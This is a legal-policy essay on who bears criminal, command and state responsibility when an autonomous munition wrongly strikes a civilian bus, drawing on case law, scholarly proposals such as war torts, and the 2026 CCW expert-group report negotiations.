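Under Additional Protocol I, attacks on civilians are grave breaches if they are committed "wilfully" and cause death or serious injury. The ICRC's commentary on the treaty interprets "wilfully" to include recklessness (Spadaro 2023, *A Weapon is No Subordinate*). According to McDougall, the UN tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda also accepted recklessness as sufficient for some crimes.

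Marta Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, has written extensively on how criminal law applies to autonomous weapons. She uses the example of a weapon programmed to attack tanks that hits a bus full of civilians. She considers recklessness insufficient under Article 30, along with *dolus eventualis*, a continental law concept that covers someone who foresees a harm as possible and accepts it. Bo (2022) reports in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* that lawyers still disagree about *dolus eventualis*.

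Bo also points out that a weapon that cannot reliably tell buses from launchers is most likely to produce an *indiscriminate* attack, one that strikes military and civilian objects without distinction. The law of war forbids such attacks, but neither treaty makes failing to distinguish a crime in itself. Judges have instead treated indiscriminate attacks as attacks on civilians, as the Yugoslav tribunal did in the cases of Tihomir Blaškić and Stanislav Galić, and the ICC in that of the Congolese commander Bosco Ntaganda. Bo thinks failing to aim properly is a different wrong from aiming at civilians.

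These precedents would be of limited help to a prosecutor. Galić's forces shelled and sniped at Sarajevo for nearly two years, so the judges could infer his intent from a long pattern of attacks. A single destroyed bus would not establish such a pattern, though ten buses hit by the same model after the army had learned of the fault might.

Even if a court accepted recklessness as sufficient, prosecutors would have to prove that the accused was aware of the risk. According to the Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, Bo found that people who work alongside these systems would often lack even this lesser mental element, because the technology changes what they perceive and understand when they act. An operator who sincerely believes the label "launcher" is not knowingly taking a risk. They may also be able to plead mistake of fact, which is a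 defence under the Rome Statute if the mistake meant they lacked the required mental element.

### Misuse, a known fault and an unforeseeable error

Suppose first that the commander wants to kill the passengers and loads the outline of a bus as the target profile. The weapon's autonomy would not prevent a conviction. McDougall thinks a prosecutor could probably prove both attacking civilians and murder or wilful killing, because a person who enters unlawful targeting instructions knows that the weapon will follow them. A programmer who secretly altered the profile could be guilty of committing the crime through an innocent commander. Human Rights Watch warns that the programmer and the operator could each blame the other. The army could usually settle that dispute by comparing the profile it received with the one on the munition, if it had kept both.

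Now suppose the commander wants to destroy launchers but has read a report that the munition misidentifies long vehicles as launchers. The verdict depends on how serious the defect is and which law the court applies. McDougall thinks a decision-maker would probably be guilty if they kept using a weapon after it became apparent that a programming error was making it attack indiscriminately. That seems right if the munition attacks nearly every bus it detects and the commander knows that several will cross the area. If the munition will hit a bus in only 5% of attacks, the commander is at most reckless. An ICC judge would then probably have to acquit, but a national court that applied the broader meaning of "wilfully" could convict if the risk was unjustified. If the commander had the report but had not read it, the commander would be negligent, which meets neither standard.

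In the remaining version, careful tests had included buses and revealed no problem. McDougall constructs a similar case to find out whether a gap exists. Her weapon has passed its legal review and extensive testing, and nobody has misused it, but it kills civilians in a way nobody predicted, too quickly for anyone to stop it. She concludes that nobody would have the mental element for a war crime. Even a recklessness standard would not be met, because a reasonable person might have released the weapon too.

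Some lawyers deny that such a case can arise. Charles Dunlap argues that deploying a weapon that one expects to attack unforeseeably is already a punishable breach of duty. Tim McFarland argues that if nobody could take adequate precautions, the attack was unlawful from the start, and that if somebody did take them, that person had control. McDougall replies that the law does not require perfection from weapons any more than from soldiers. An army can lawfully use a weapon that has performed well in tests, and that weapon may still go wrong. The munition's 300 successful tests support her argument, since they were compatible with one wrong strike in 100 attacks.

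### An operator who watches and does nothing

Another legal problem arises when an operator supervising the weapon chooses not to intervene. Suppose the operator recognises the bus with 12 seconds to spare, has a working abort button, and decides to let the passengers die. Morally this is close to shooting them. But the treaties describe war crimes as things people do, such as "directing" or "launching" an attack, and the operator only failed to stop one.

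According to Bo, most national criminal laws treat a failure to act as equivalent to an act if the person had a duty to prevent the harm. Additional Protocol I also requires states to repress grave breaches that result from such failures. The Rome Statute's drafters deleted a general rule of this kind, and scholars disagree about what follows from the deletion. The ICC might therefore be unable to convict even this operator of attacking civilians.

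Neither treaty makes it a war crime in itself to fail to take the precautions that the law of war requires, such as calling off an attack on civilians, but Bo argues that those rules could be the source of the duty to act. The operator must also have been able to carry out that duty, a requirement that would protect someone watching six munitions at once. An operator who had only one munition to watch and missed the bus while reading messages on a phone would also escape conviction, but because the failure was only negligent.

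The Asser Institute's *Meaningful human control over autonomous weapons and international criminal law* describes Bo's remedy as a treaty that imposes duties to act on individual operators and ensures that they can take the necessary precautions. The second requirement is essential because, without it, the treaty would make it easier to prosecute operators for failures that their equipment made almost inevitable.

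### Command responsibility

Command responsibility is a superior's criminal liability for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. It looks promising because it can require less than intent. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander can be liable for crimes they should have known about. Spadaro lists three elements: a superior–subordinate relationship, actual or constructive knowledge of the crimes, and a failure to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent and repress them. The subordinate must also have committed a crime or been about to commit one.

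Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) argue in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* that an autonomous weapon can be a subordinate. As Spadaro reports their argument, commanders can direct the weapon, replace it, withdraw it, and limit where and when it operates, much as they can with soldiers. She objects that commanders make the same decisions about every weapon. When the ICC tried Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, the judges listed signs that a superior has effective control, including the power to promote and discipline members of the force and to ensure that they obey orders. Several of these make no sense for a machine. Unlike machines, soldiers can also be deterred by the threat of punishment, and armies train them on the assumption that they have common sense and a basic morality.

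Spadaro is more convincing here. If setting an area and a time limit for a munition made it the commander's subordinate, a naval mine with a timer would be a subordinate too. Treating the munition as a soldier also diverts attention from the commander's decision to use it.

**Has the munition committed a crime?** A crime requires a mental element, which Human Rights Watch argues a robot cannot have. Buchan and Tsagourias reply that the prohibited act should be enough. They rely on cases in which a superior who failed to prevent a killing may be liable even though the subordinate is excused, for example because of a mental disorder. Spadaro answers that excuses are exceptional, while machines never have the mental element, so extending the exception to every autonomous weapon would in effect create a new rule.

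The requirement of an underlying crime can also prevent a commander from being held liable when all the subordinates are human. Suppose a colonel learns that the munition has destroyed a bus but tells nobody. Six weeks later, a lieutenant who knows nothing about it, because the colonel kept quiet, releases another munition of the same model, which hits a second bus. The lieutenant has committed no crime, so on Spadaro's account the colonel cannot be liable for failing to prevent one. A prosecutor could charge the colonel directly, but would then have to prove the full mental element.

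A commander's criminal liability can depend on what notice they had. The Yugoslav tribunal required that a superior "had reason to know" of the crimes. Its appeal judges in *Blaškić* rejected a negligence standard and required information that put the superior on notice. Malik and colleagues quote the judges' warning that "the knowledge of any kind of risk, however low, does not suffice". The Rome Statute's "should have known" standard is broader, but a machine may still act too quickly to give its commander any warning of the harm. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) adds that commanders often lack technical expertise.

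If the munition sends back no pictures, any notice has to come earlier, from tests or previous attacks. Human Rights Watch asks whether one robot's unlawful act would give notice about others of the same model. It usually should if the fault is known and the software is identical, because every copy of the munition will probably make the same mistake in the same conditions, whereas one soldier's crime reveals little about the rest of the battalion. Spadaro also thinks that a first malfunction puts both the operator and the superior on notice, and that the superior may then have to ground the system until engineers have corrected it.

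Prevention is easier than Human Rights Watch makes it sound. The organization is right that nobody can meaningfully punish a robot, and that a commander may be unable to interrupt an attack at machine speed or over a broken radio link. But Spadaro mentions other measures, such as training operators to understand malfunctions and deactivate the system, requiring reports on attacks, and restricting where and for how long they use the weapon. The colonel could have prevented the second attack with one order at any time in those six weeks.

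Judges may still be cautious about what they expect of superiors far from the scene. The ICC's appeal judges acquitted Bemba in 2018, and McDougall attributes this at least partly to their deference to him as a remote commander. She thinks nearly all the cases require a real dereliction of duty. She argues that a commander guilty of this in relation to an autonomous weapon could probably be prosecuted as a perpetrator, without pretending that the machine was a soldier. This is too optimistic in the case of the colonel, whose silence was a serious dereliction but may not show intent to kill anyone.

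Human Rights Watch concludes that autonomous weapons would leave a gap in criminal accountability and that states should ban them. Its four objections to command responsibility are mostly sound, but they show only that this doctrine does not fit machines. They do not rule out convicting people on other grounds, and the organisation itself accepts that someone who deployed such a weapon to kill civilians could be guilty.

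### Human mistakes also go unpunished

Kevin Jon Heller, a law professor in Copenhagen who also advises the ICC's prosecutor on war crimes, thinks critics exaggerate the accountability gap. Heller (2023) defends autonomous weapons against the objection that they are not human. His argument about accountability, which Bo quotes in her reply, starts with cases that involve no autonomous weapon. If a normally reliable cruise missile malfunctions and kills civilians, the soldier who fired it is not a criminal if he had no reason to suspect a fault. A soldier who attacks a civilian vehicle while genuinely believing it is an enemy tank is not a criminal either. Since nobody can be convicted in these cases, Heller argues that autonomous weapons are objectionable on this ground only if they widen the existing gap. He expects them to make fewer mistakes than soldiers, so the gap might shrink.

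In *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, a 2025 reply in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, Bo accepts that courts seldom try anyone for unlawful attacks in combat. But she attributes this partly to avoidable choices, including laws written mainly for intended harm and a lack of political will to deal with other harm. She cites Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe how everyone in a chain of targeting decisions can blame someone else. The analyst thinks the commander wanted a low casualty estimate, while the commander thinks the intelligence was good. Existing practice is a poor standard for judging new weapons if it lets people excuse avoidable failures as "mistakes".

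Bo also doubts that anyone can compare human errors with machine errors. Armies lack good statistics on human mistakes, and most military AI works alongside people, so a single failure may combine a biased data set, a misleading screen and a hurried officer. She expects prosecutors to rely more on failures to act and on whether the risk was foreseeable. As of her reply, nobody had been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or an AI-enabled targeting system.

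*The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2025) defends comparing autonomous weapons with human soldiers. Heller would allow an autonomous weapon only where it complies with the law of war at least as well as human soldiers do, and would require the state that wants to use it to prove this. He accepts that autonomous weapons may never meet this standard in close fighting in cities. He also argues that psychologists have studied human error well enough to make the comparison possible. The paper does not address Bo's argument that the accountability gap for human mistakes is avoidable.

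Part of the disagreement comes from two ways of measuring the gap. Suppose human pilots would make 100 wrong strikes in a war, and a court could convict someone for 10 of them. Autonomous weapons would make only 40 wrong strikes, but a court could convict someone for just one:

| | Human pilots | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong strikes | 100 | 40 |
| Strikes for which a court could convict someone | 10 | 1 |
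| Strikes for which it could convict nobody | 90 | 39 |
| Share for which it could convict nobody | 90% | 97.5% |

The gap has shrunk by more than half in number, as Heller predicts, but has grown as a share of wrongful strikes. Heller's count matters more to people at risk of being hit, and it is a good answer to anyone who would ban a safer weapon solely because convictions would be rarer. But it does not justify leaving the law unchanged. If a new offence could raise the number of convictions from 1 to 10 without punishing innocent people or increasing the number of wrongful strikes, the fact that human mistakes go unpunished would be no argument against it.

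### Offences of reckless or negligent deployment

McDougall, who helped negotiate amendments to the Rome Statute for Australia, holds that states could close any gap by changing the law. She reviews several proposals, which differ in whom they would punish and for what:

| Who proposed it | Who could be guilty | What a prosecutor would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Peter Margulies | A commander who supervises the weapon | A failure of "dynamic diligence", under a modified form of command responsibility |
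| Neha Jain | The commander who reviews the weapon's abilities and authorises its use in an operation | The commander should have been aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and missing it was a gross departure from reasonable care |
| Geoffrey Corn | Officials who procure and field the weapon | Objectively foreseeable failures in reviewing the weapon and checking that it complied with the law |
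| Hin-Yan Liu | Whoever procures or authorises the weapon | Only that they introduced it into the conflict |

The diligence Margulies describes would include real-time monitoring, technical expertise, frequent reviews of the weapon's output, and limits on time, distance and expected civilian harm. McFarland and Tim McCormack considered prosecuting developers as accessories. They found that this would usually fail under current law, because developers finish their work before the conflict starts and rarely act for the purpose of helping someone commit a crime. McDougall notes that even if states removed those obstacles, an accessory needs a principal offender, and her test case has none.

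Jain's proposal fits the bus case best. It would cover a commander who never opened the test report, and perhaps one who skipped Monday's briefing, if skipping it was careless enough. An offence limited to recklessness would cover neither. It would also give officers a reason not to read test reports, because a commander who read about the trouble with long vehicles and released the munition anyway could go to prison, while one who never opened the report could not.

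McDougall reports that the main objection to lowering the mental element is that it would create scapegoats. Spadaro objects to extending command responsibility in this way because it would make whoever was nominally in control liable, contrary to the principle that nobody deserves punishment without fault. That objection is strong against Liu's proposal, which would convict even a careful official and, as McDougall observes, would amount to a ban on the weapons. It is weaker against Jain's, because gross negligence is a kind of fault, and many countries already punish drivers and doctors who kill people through it. The danger of scapegoats depends more on whether prosecutors also examine the people who wrote the 90-page report and allowed two days to read it. Corn's proposal would help because it concerns the officials who chose the weapon and checked how others had tested it.

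Legislators would also have to decide whether the offence requires a death. If the crime were exposing civilians to a substantial and unjustified risk by releasing a weapon, a prosecutor could rely on the test report, the release order and the traffic in the area. The prosecutor would not need to prove whether the pipes or the heat sensor caused the attack, or even that the munition hit anything. Drunk driving is similarly an offence whether or not the driver crashes. Such an offence would suit weapons whose failures are understood only afterwards, because the evidence of fault would exist before anyone could explain what the weapon did. The maximum sentence should be lower than for murder, since the offender did not intend to kill.

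An offence that applied only to autonomous weapons could make civilians less safe. A commander who feared prosecution for releasing the munition might use artillery instead, even if artillery was twice as likely to hit a bus. To avoid this, the offence should cover unjustified risks from any weapon, and a court should ask what alternatives the commander had. Heller's comparison with human soldiers can help a court judge whether a risk was justified.

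None of the fault-based proposals would cover McDougall's test case, in which everyone took proper care. She acknowledges this, and treats the choice between tolerating the remaining risk and making someone criminally responsible for it as a matter of policy. States could write a law under which someone could always be prosecuted, but a conviction in her test case would punish a person who did nothing wrong, which is the unfairness to commanders that Sparrow wanted to avoid.

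McDougall thinks criminal law is the wrong place to begin. The Rome Statute's weapons crimes all rest on earlier prohibitions, and states considering amendments ask whether one exists. In her words, conduct should be "prohibited before it is criminalised, not prohibited because it is not criminalised". This is a good reply to the argument that a lack of convictions justifies a ban, but a weaker objection to an offence of taking unjustified risks, since the law of war already requires commanders to take feasible precautions. Commanders and judges still have no agreed standard for how reliable a weapon must be and how much its user must know about it, so a commander could not easily tell in advance whether releasing a weapon would be criminal.

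Amending the Rome Statute would also leave out some of the states most likely to use these weapons, since the United States, Russia and China have not joined the ICC. National military law may be a quicker route. American service members, for example, can already face a court-martial for neglecting their duties, so a government could specify the duties of anyone who approves, supervises or releases an autonomous weapon. But the same government would then decide whether to prosecute its own officers, and the commanders involved in the Patriot, *Vincennes* and Minab attacks have so far faced no prosecution.

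## What states owe for wrongful attacks and what rules they have agreed

Even if no court could convict the commander who released the munition, the commander's state may be responsible for what happened to the bus. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules of state responsibility in articles it completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of them as binding custom. Under the articles, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations, whether or not any individual is guilty of a crime.

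### Attribution, breach and reparation

Attribution is usually straightforward. An army is an organ of its state, so under Article 4 its conduct counts as the state's own. Under Article 7, this holds even if soldiers disobey their orders. Nayak and colleagues point out that it makes no difference whether a person or a machine carried out the final act. The attack on the bus is therefore attributable to the state, just as artillery fire by its army would be.

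Holding the state responsible is harder if its army gives the munition to an allied militia, which then releases it. Under Article 8, the militia's conduct counts as the state's only if the state instructed, directed or controlled it. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, set a demanding test for control in 1986, after Nicaragua complained about American support for rebels. According to Nayak and colleagues, a state can finance, organise and equip a force, select its targets and plan an operation as a whole without having the "effective control" the test requires. A government might therefore escape responsibility for the attack by leaving the release to the militia. It could still have broken other duties by supplying a weapon it knew the militia would misuse.

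The other condition is a breach. Civilian deaths do not prove one, so the families' government would have to show that the army broke a particular rule, such as the duty to take feasible precautions. This is much easier than proving a war crime, because carelessness can be enough and because a tribunal can consider the army as a whole. In the weapons programme that never tested loaded buses, no single team's mistake would be a matter for a criminal court, but together the mistakes may show that the army did not take feasible precautions to avoid hitting buses.

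A claims commission made this kind of finding after the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia. On 5 June 1998, Eritrean aircraft set out to bomb the airport at Mekele in northern Ethiopia, but two of their four sorties hit a neighbourhood and its school, killing 53 civilians. In 2004, the commission rejected Ethiopia's charge that Eritrea had aimed at civilians. It did not establish exactly why the bombs fell there, but it noted that the programmers and pilots were inexperienced, and held Eritrea liable for failing to take all feasible precautions. This is an encouraging precedent for weapons that engineers understand only afterwards, or not at all, because the commission could judge Eritrea's preparations without a full explanation of the error.

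A responsible state must stop the wrongful conduct if it is continuing, give guarantees against repetition if the circumstances call for them, and make full reparation. Since nothing can bring back the passengers, the state would owe compensation and probably what the articles call *satisfaction*, such as an apology or an acknowledgement of the breach. A guarantee against repetition could be to ground the model until engineers have corrected the target profile.

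These duties are hard to enforce in court. The ICJ can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and individuals can't bring one. The families therefore depend on their own government, which may prefer to trade the claim for something else or drop it. If the army was fighting rebels in its own country and the passengers were citizens of that country, there may be no other government to bring a claim.

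### When an honest mistake breaches no rule

The state may also owe nothing in the version of the bus case where careful tests had included buses and revealed no problem. If the design, testing, purchase and release were all reasonable on the information available at the time, the state may not have breached any obligation.

Some lawyers hold, more strictly, that a state breaks the rule of distinction whenever it makes a civilian object the target of an attack, however understandable the error. The munition selected the bus as its target, but if the attack began at activation, as the ICRC holds, the commander directed it at launchers. The ICRC's view makes commanders think more carefully before release, but it may also make it harder to find a breach in what the munition did 40 minutes later.

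Much then depends on who decides whether a mistake was reasonable. On 29 August 2021, an American drone crew in Kabul followed a white car for hours, believing that it carried explosives for an attack on the airport. The driver was an aid worker, and the strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Air Force's inspector general found errors of execution, confirmation bias and poor communication, but no violation of the law of war. He called the strike "an honest mistake". The families had no outside tribunal to hear their case. Such a tribunal might have agreed with him, but it might also have asked whether a process with so many errors met the duty to take feasible precautions.

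Whoever brings a claim must normally prove the breach, and with an autonomous weapon the other side holds nearly all the evidence. In 1949, in a case about mines that had damaged British warships off Albania, the ICJ accepted that a victim state may rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence if the other state has exclusive control of the territory where the events happened. A tribunal could extend this reasoning to an army that kept no copy of the munition's software. Deleting the data after 30 days would then be risky for the army.

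### Crootof's proposal of war torts

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, wants states to pay in more of these cases. In domestic law, a *tort* is a wrong, usually not a crime, for which the victim can claim compensation. In *War Torts* (2016), she observed that an autonomous weapon might sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without any individual acting intentionally or recklessly, so nobody would be criminally liable. She compared this with the Industrial Revolution, when tort law developed in response to the many unintended injuries caused by railways and factories. She proposed recognising "war torts", serious violations of IHL for which the state is responsible.

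This version still required a violation. In a second article, published in 2022, Crootof went further and proposed that states pay for civilian harm from lawful acts as well, with any weapon. The change matters most for the hardest version of the bus case:

| Version of the bus case | Could the ICC convict someone? | Has the state breached IHL? | Would the state pay under the 2022 proposal? |
|---|---|---|---|
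| The commander loads the outline of a bus as the target profile | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The commander reads a warning about long vehicles and releases the munition over a busy road | Probably not | Probably | Yes |
| Several teams each make a small mistake, and nobody tests loaded buses | No | Perhaps | Yes |
| Careful tests include buses and reveal no problem | No | Probably not | Yes |

There is a good argument for the last row. The army chose to run the risk and benefited from the weapon, while the passengers did neither. A government that takes a farmer's field to build a road pays for the field even though it has done nothing wrong, and it would be odd to owe the farmer more than the passengers' families.

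In *Mind the Gap*, Human Rights Watch argued that no-fault compensation would deny victims the moral satisfaction of seeing someone blamed and would do little to deter. This objection is only partly right, because the deterrent effect depends on the size of the payments. Human Rights Watch also found it hard to imagine many governments agreeing to such a scheme, and no state has.

Suppose an army plans 1,000 attacks and expects the munition to hit ten buses, killing 20 people each time. A $20 million test programme would reduce the ten to four. If the army must pay $250,000 for each death, each bus costs it $5 million, so the tests would save $30 million and be worth running on financial grounds alone. But Germany paid only $5,000 per victim after a German colonel called in a 2009 airstrike on two hijacked fuel tankers near Kunduz, Afghanistan, that killed scores of people. At that rate,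 the tests would save just $600,000, and an army that cared only about its budget would not run them. Low compensation could even make matters worse if officials came to regard it as a fee that entitled them to take the risk.

A country defending itself against invasion may do everything the law requires and still harm many civilians in its own occupied towns. Under a no-fault scheme, it would owe compensation for harm done in a war it did not start, perhaps more than it could afford. An international fund could pay the victims first and recover the money from the aggressor, but only if somebody could make the aggressor pay.

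Nayak and colleagues, who agree with Crootof about the problem, have drafted treaty language for autonomous cyber weapons that does not go as far as no-fault liability. A state that authorises such a weapon would be responsible for harm from the weapon's autonomous actions within the terms of the authorisation, even if no human was involved in the particular attack. The state would have a defence if it could show both that it had enough control over the weapon, as measured by their numerical score, and that the weapon acted outside its programmed parameters.

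Putting the burden of proof on the state is an improvement, since the state has the records. The wording about parameters is a problem, because if the authorisation covered launchers, the government could argue that it did not cover an attack on a bus. Yet misclassifying vehicles inside the assigned area is the failure a victim would complain about. A drafter could avoid this dispute by making the state responsible for anything the weapon does after release, unless someone else has taken control of it.

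### Why victims can rarely sue

Families who can't persuade a government to act might go to court themselves. If they sue in their own country, they run into *state immunity*, the rule that one state's courts do not judge another state's sovereign acts. Italian courts allowed claims against Germany for Nazi crimes, including one by Luigi Ferrini, whom German forces had deported to forced labour. In 2012, the ICJ held that Italy had violated Germany's immunity, despite the gravity of the crimes and the fact that German forces had committed some of them on Italian soil. The court stressed that immunity only bars the proceedings and does not cancel the underlying responsibility. That is legally correct, but it doesn't help a family that has nowhere else to bring a claim.

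If victims or their relatives sue in the attacking state's own courts, domestic law may protect the government. The main American statute on claims against the government excludes those arising from wartime combat and those arising in a foreign country. Relatives of people killed when a US cruiser shot down Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States and several companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the case, even though the cruiser's crew had misidentified the aircraft. It reasoned that armed forces in combat owe no duty of reasonable care to the people they direct force against, and that letting the families sue the manufacturers would impose the same duty indirectly.

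Manufacturers have a further defence, which the US Supreme Court recognised in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter had crashed into the sea, and its co-pilot drowned, allegedly because the escape hatch opened outwards against the water. The court held that a supplier is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if:

1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
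2. the equipment conformed to them; and
3. the supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The munition's manufacturer could probably meet all three conditions. The army approved a specification requiring the munition to classify 98 out of 100 vehicles correctly, the munition did so, and nobody at the company knew about the pipes. The third condition encourages a company to pass on bad test results but gives it no reason to look for them, because a supplier that has not tested loaded buses has no known danger to report. American courts have disagreed about how much protection contractors keep when they act against the military's instructions, so a company that secretly cut short the agreed tests would have a weaker claim to it.

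These rules have reasonable justifications. Judges are poorly placed to second-guess decisions made in battle, and a company that feared ruin from one misidentified target might refuse to build air defences. But together the rules protect both the government and the supplier from liability for the same act.

### What voluntary payments leave out

Governments often pay anyway, as a favour and without admitting any obligation. The United States made such *ex gratia* payments after Flight 655, and from 2020 Congress set aside up to $3 million a year for the Pentagon to make them. The money can reach a family in weeks, without lawyers or proof of who was at fault, which helps a lot when someone has just lost a parent's income.

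How much a state pays depends heavily on who is claiming. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. Planners had put the wrong building on the target list, and the databases that should have caught the error listed the embassy at its old address. The United States paid $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, but called the payment voluntary and denied any legal liability. It later paid another $28 million for the building. The relatives at Kunduz had no powerful government behind them. They sued in Germany, and in 2016 its highest civil court rejected their claim, holding among other things that the colonel could not have recognised that civilians were at the site.

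An *ex gratia* payment admits no breach, so it creates no duty to explain the attack or to guarantee that it won't happen again. For an autonomous weapon, the explanation and the guarantee may be the most valuable parts of reparation. Suppose the army pays the bus passengers' families within a month, and the engineers report two months later. The families have no claim to the report. If the army meant the payment to close the matter, it may also be less eager to find out whether other buses are at risk.

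### From guiding principles to a draft on accountability

States could require more of themselves by treaty. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the CCW's members set up an expert group on these weapons at a 2016 review conference and endorsed 11 guiding principles in 2019. One is that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Another requires accountability under existing law, including through a responsible chain of human command. In 2022, the group restated the existing rule that a state is responsible for its internationally wrongful acts involving these weapons.

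The principles reject one of Sparrow's candidates, the weapon itself, and don't choose among the others. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS went into more detail. It provided that:

- states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible "at all times" for their decisions about these weapons;
- states must ensure individual accountability, including through a responsible chain of human command and control;
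- states must take all appropriate steps to prevent and suppress violations; and
- states must have effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may involve violations of IHL, and to act on them.

Under the draft, states also "should" provide understandable interfaces, guidance and training. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots welcomed this part of the draft in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), but argued that responsibility means little unless people have meaningful control over the weapon.

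The duty to investigate is the most useful item for the bus case, but it has two weaknesses. The army investigates itself, and it has to do so only if the incident may have involved a violation. An army that decides on the first day that it made an honest mistake could conclude that it has nothing to investigate, although it can't know whether the mistake was reasonable until it has looked. A duty to investigate every unexpected strike on civilians would prevent this. The draft also did not cover preserving data, publishing findings or paying victims.

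### What changed by September 2026

UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a further draft from June, a draft final report from July, a revision circulated on 3 September and the report itself. The group adopted the report in the early hours of 5 September, but the official date is 4 September because the chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, had proposed to "stop the clock", which lets diplomats finish late without missing a deadline. The text was not yet public when the Netherlands announced the agreement, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

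Statements by the chair, Türkiye and Human Rights Watch show how the result differs from the December draft:

| Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
| The law that the weapon's use must comply with | International law, "in particular IHL" | IHL only, according to Human Rights Watch; "international law applicable in armed conflict", according to the chair |
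| Ethical considerations | The chain of command must give them due regard | Removed |
| Design and development | Must take the prohibitions and requirements into account | References removed |
| Making, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL | States "shall refrain", with exceptions for training and countermeasures | Removed |
| Legal reviews of weapons | States "should" conduct them | "Must", according to Türkiye, but only as far as each state's existing obligations require |
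| Responsibility and accountability | The duties listed above | Still covered, but the chair softened or shortened some of them |

The disagreement in the second row could matter to families because human rights law can apply in armed conflict alongside IHL. In some places, such as Europe, it gives relatives a right to an effective investigation and a court to complain to. The chair's phrase leaves room for human rights law, but Human Rights Watch's reading does not.

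The text on investigations became slightly less prescriptive. When the chair presented his revision on 3 September, he said he had changed two paragraphs near the end to reflect states' differing obligations. One of them now contained only the essence "without dictating or interfering in internal matters", he said, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript. He did not name that paragraph's subject, but the order of the drafts suggests it was internal investigations.

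Delegates spent much of the week on the small change in word order in the first row. In the new order, "human" describes only the judgement, so the control might come from something else, such as a software limit on the area. Britain supported the change because it regarded human control as one part of a broader set of controls (United Nations, 2026). Israel feared that some readers would take "human judgement and control" to require continuous supervision. Singapore objected on practical grounds to a related proposal that people keep the ability to act on their judgement throughout an operation, because an air-defence system may have only seconds to respond, too little time for anyone to intervene meaningfully.

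Panama considered human control necessary for working out who is legally responsible after a violation. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the same meeting, urged states to add the word "human" to both nouns. The ICRC took a middle position, telling the group that IHL does not necessarily require direct human control of the weapon but does require humans to control its *effects* in each attack.

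The ICRC's position seems stronger. A commander who chooses an area without a road can keep the munition from hitting buses, even without intervening after its release. An operator who has a button but can't see what the munition is approaching lacks that control. But someone also has to choose the software limit, and the new wording will make responsibility harder to trace if a government can cite a mixture of technical and human controls without naming who set each one.

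In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC also regretted the earlier loss of a limit that restricted targets to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles and tanks. Its example is a bus that carries soldiers for a while but returns to civilian use before the strike, a change that a target profile cannot detect.

### Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability

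Of everything the group cut, the words "predictable", "reliable", "traceable" and "explainable" attracted the most attention. They were not in the December draft, but by July it included a paragraph that, according to the ICRC, required these weapons to have all four qualities. United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026) records that Mexico welcomed three of the words on 2 September. The next day, the chair kept the paragraph and added clarifications, while acknowledging that some delegations did not regard the words as agreed terms in IHL. Human Rights Watch reported that the words were no longer in the report when the group adopted it.

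In the bus case, a *predictable* munition would be one whose user could tell in advance what it would do over a road, and a *reliable* one would do it nearly every time. *Explainability* would let the engineers find out why the munition gave the bus a launcher score of 0.93. *Traceability* would let investigators follow the attack back through the records to the people who set the threshold and chose the area. Stop Killer Robots argued that nobody can adequately understand a weapon's effects without these qualities.

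The deletion matters less for the first pair. The December draft already prohibited using a weapon whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires, and a commander can hardly anticipate the effects of an unpredictable munition. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair described a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects when he presented the adopted report. But that requirement covers only what people expect before an attack, and nothing in his account replaces explainability and traceability, which concern what can be learned afterwards. An army could comply with everything he described and still keep no record from which anyone could reconstruct the attack.

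Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text, though it does not say which state asked for which deletion. Austria complained of fundamental changes that a few delegations had brought up at the last minute. The positions behind them differ:

- **The United States** told the group on 3 September that its main concern was legal accuracy, meaning that the text should state existing law correctly and clearly mark anything that isn't law. It had earlier argued that "human judgment and control" was a new term and not an IHL requirement, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.
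- **Russia** accepts that human control helps to ensure compliance with IHL, but wants each state to decide what form it takes. It sees no convincing case for new restrictions, and thinks these weapons could reduce the harm of war.
- **Türkiye** joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new obligations and does not require constant direct control. According to the United Nations transcript, it also put on record that nothing in the report requires anyone to share proprietary technology, source code or training data.

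The American objection describes current law fairly, since no IHL treaty uses the word "traceable". But it is a weak reason to leave the word out of a list of elements for a possible new instrument, which could add to the law if states wanted. Türkiye's reservation matters more in practice for an investigation, because engineers need the software to replay an attack. The school strike in Minab showed how much can depend on a private supplier's product. A government could respect trade secrets and still give investigators access under a duty of confidentiality.

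### The American directive

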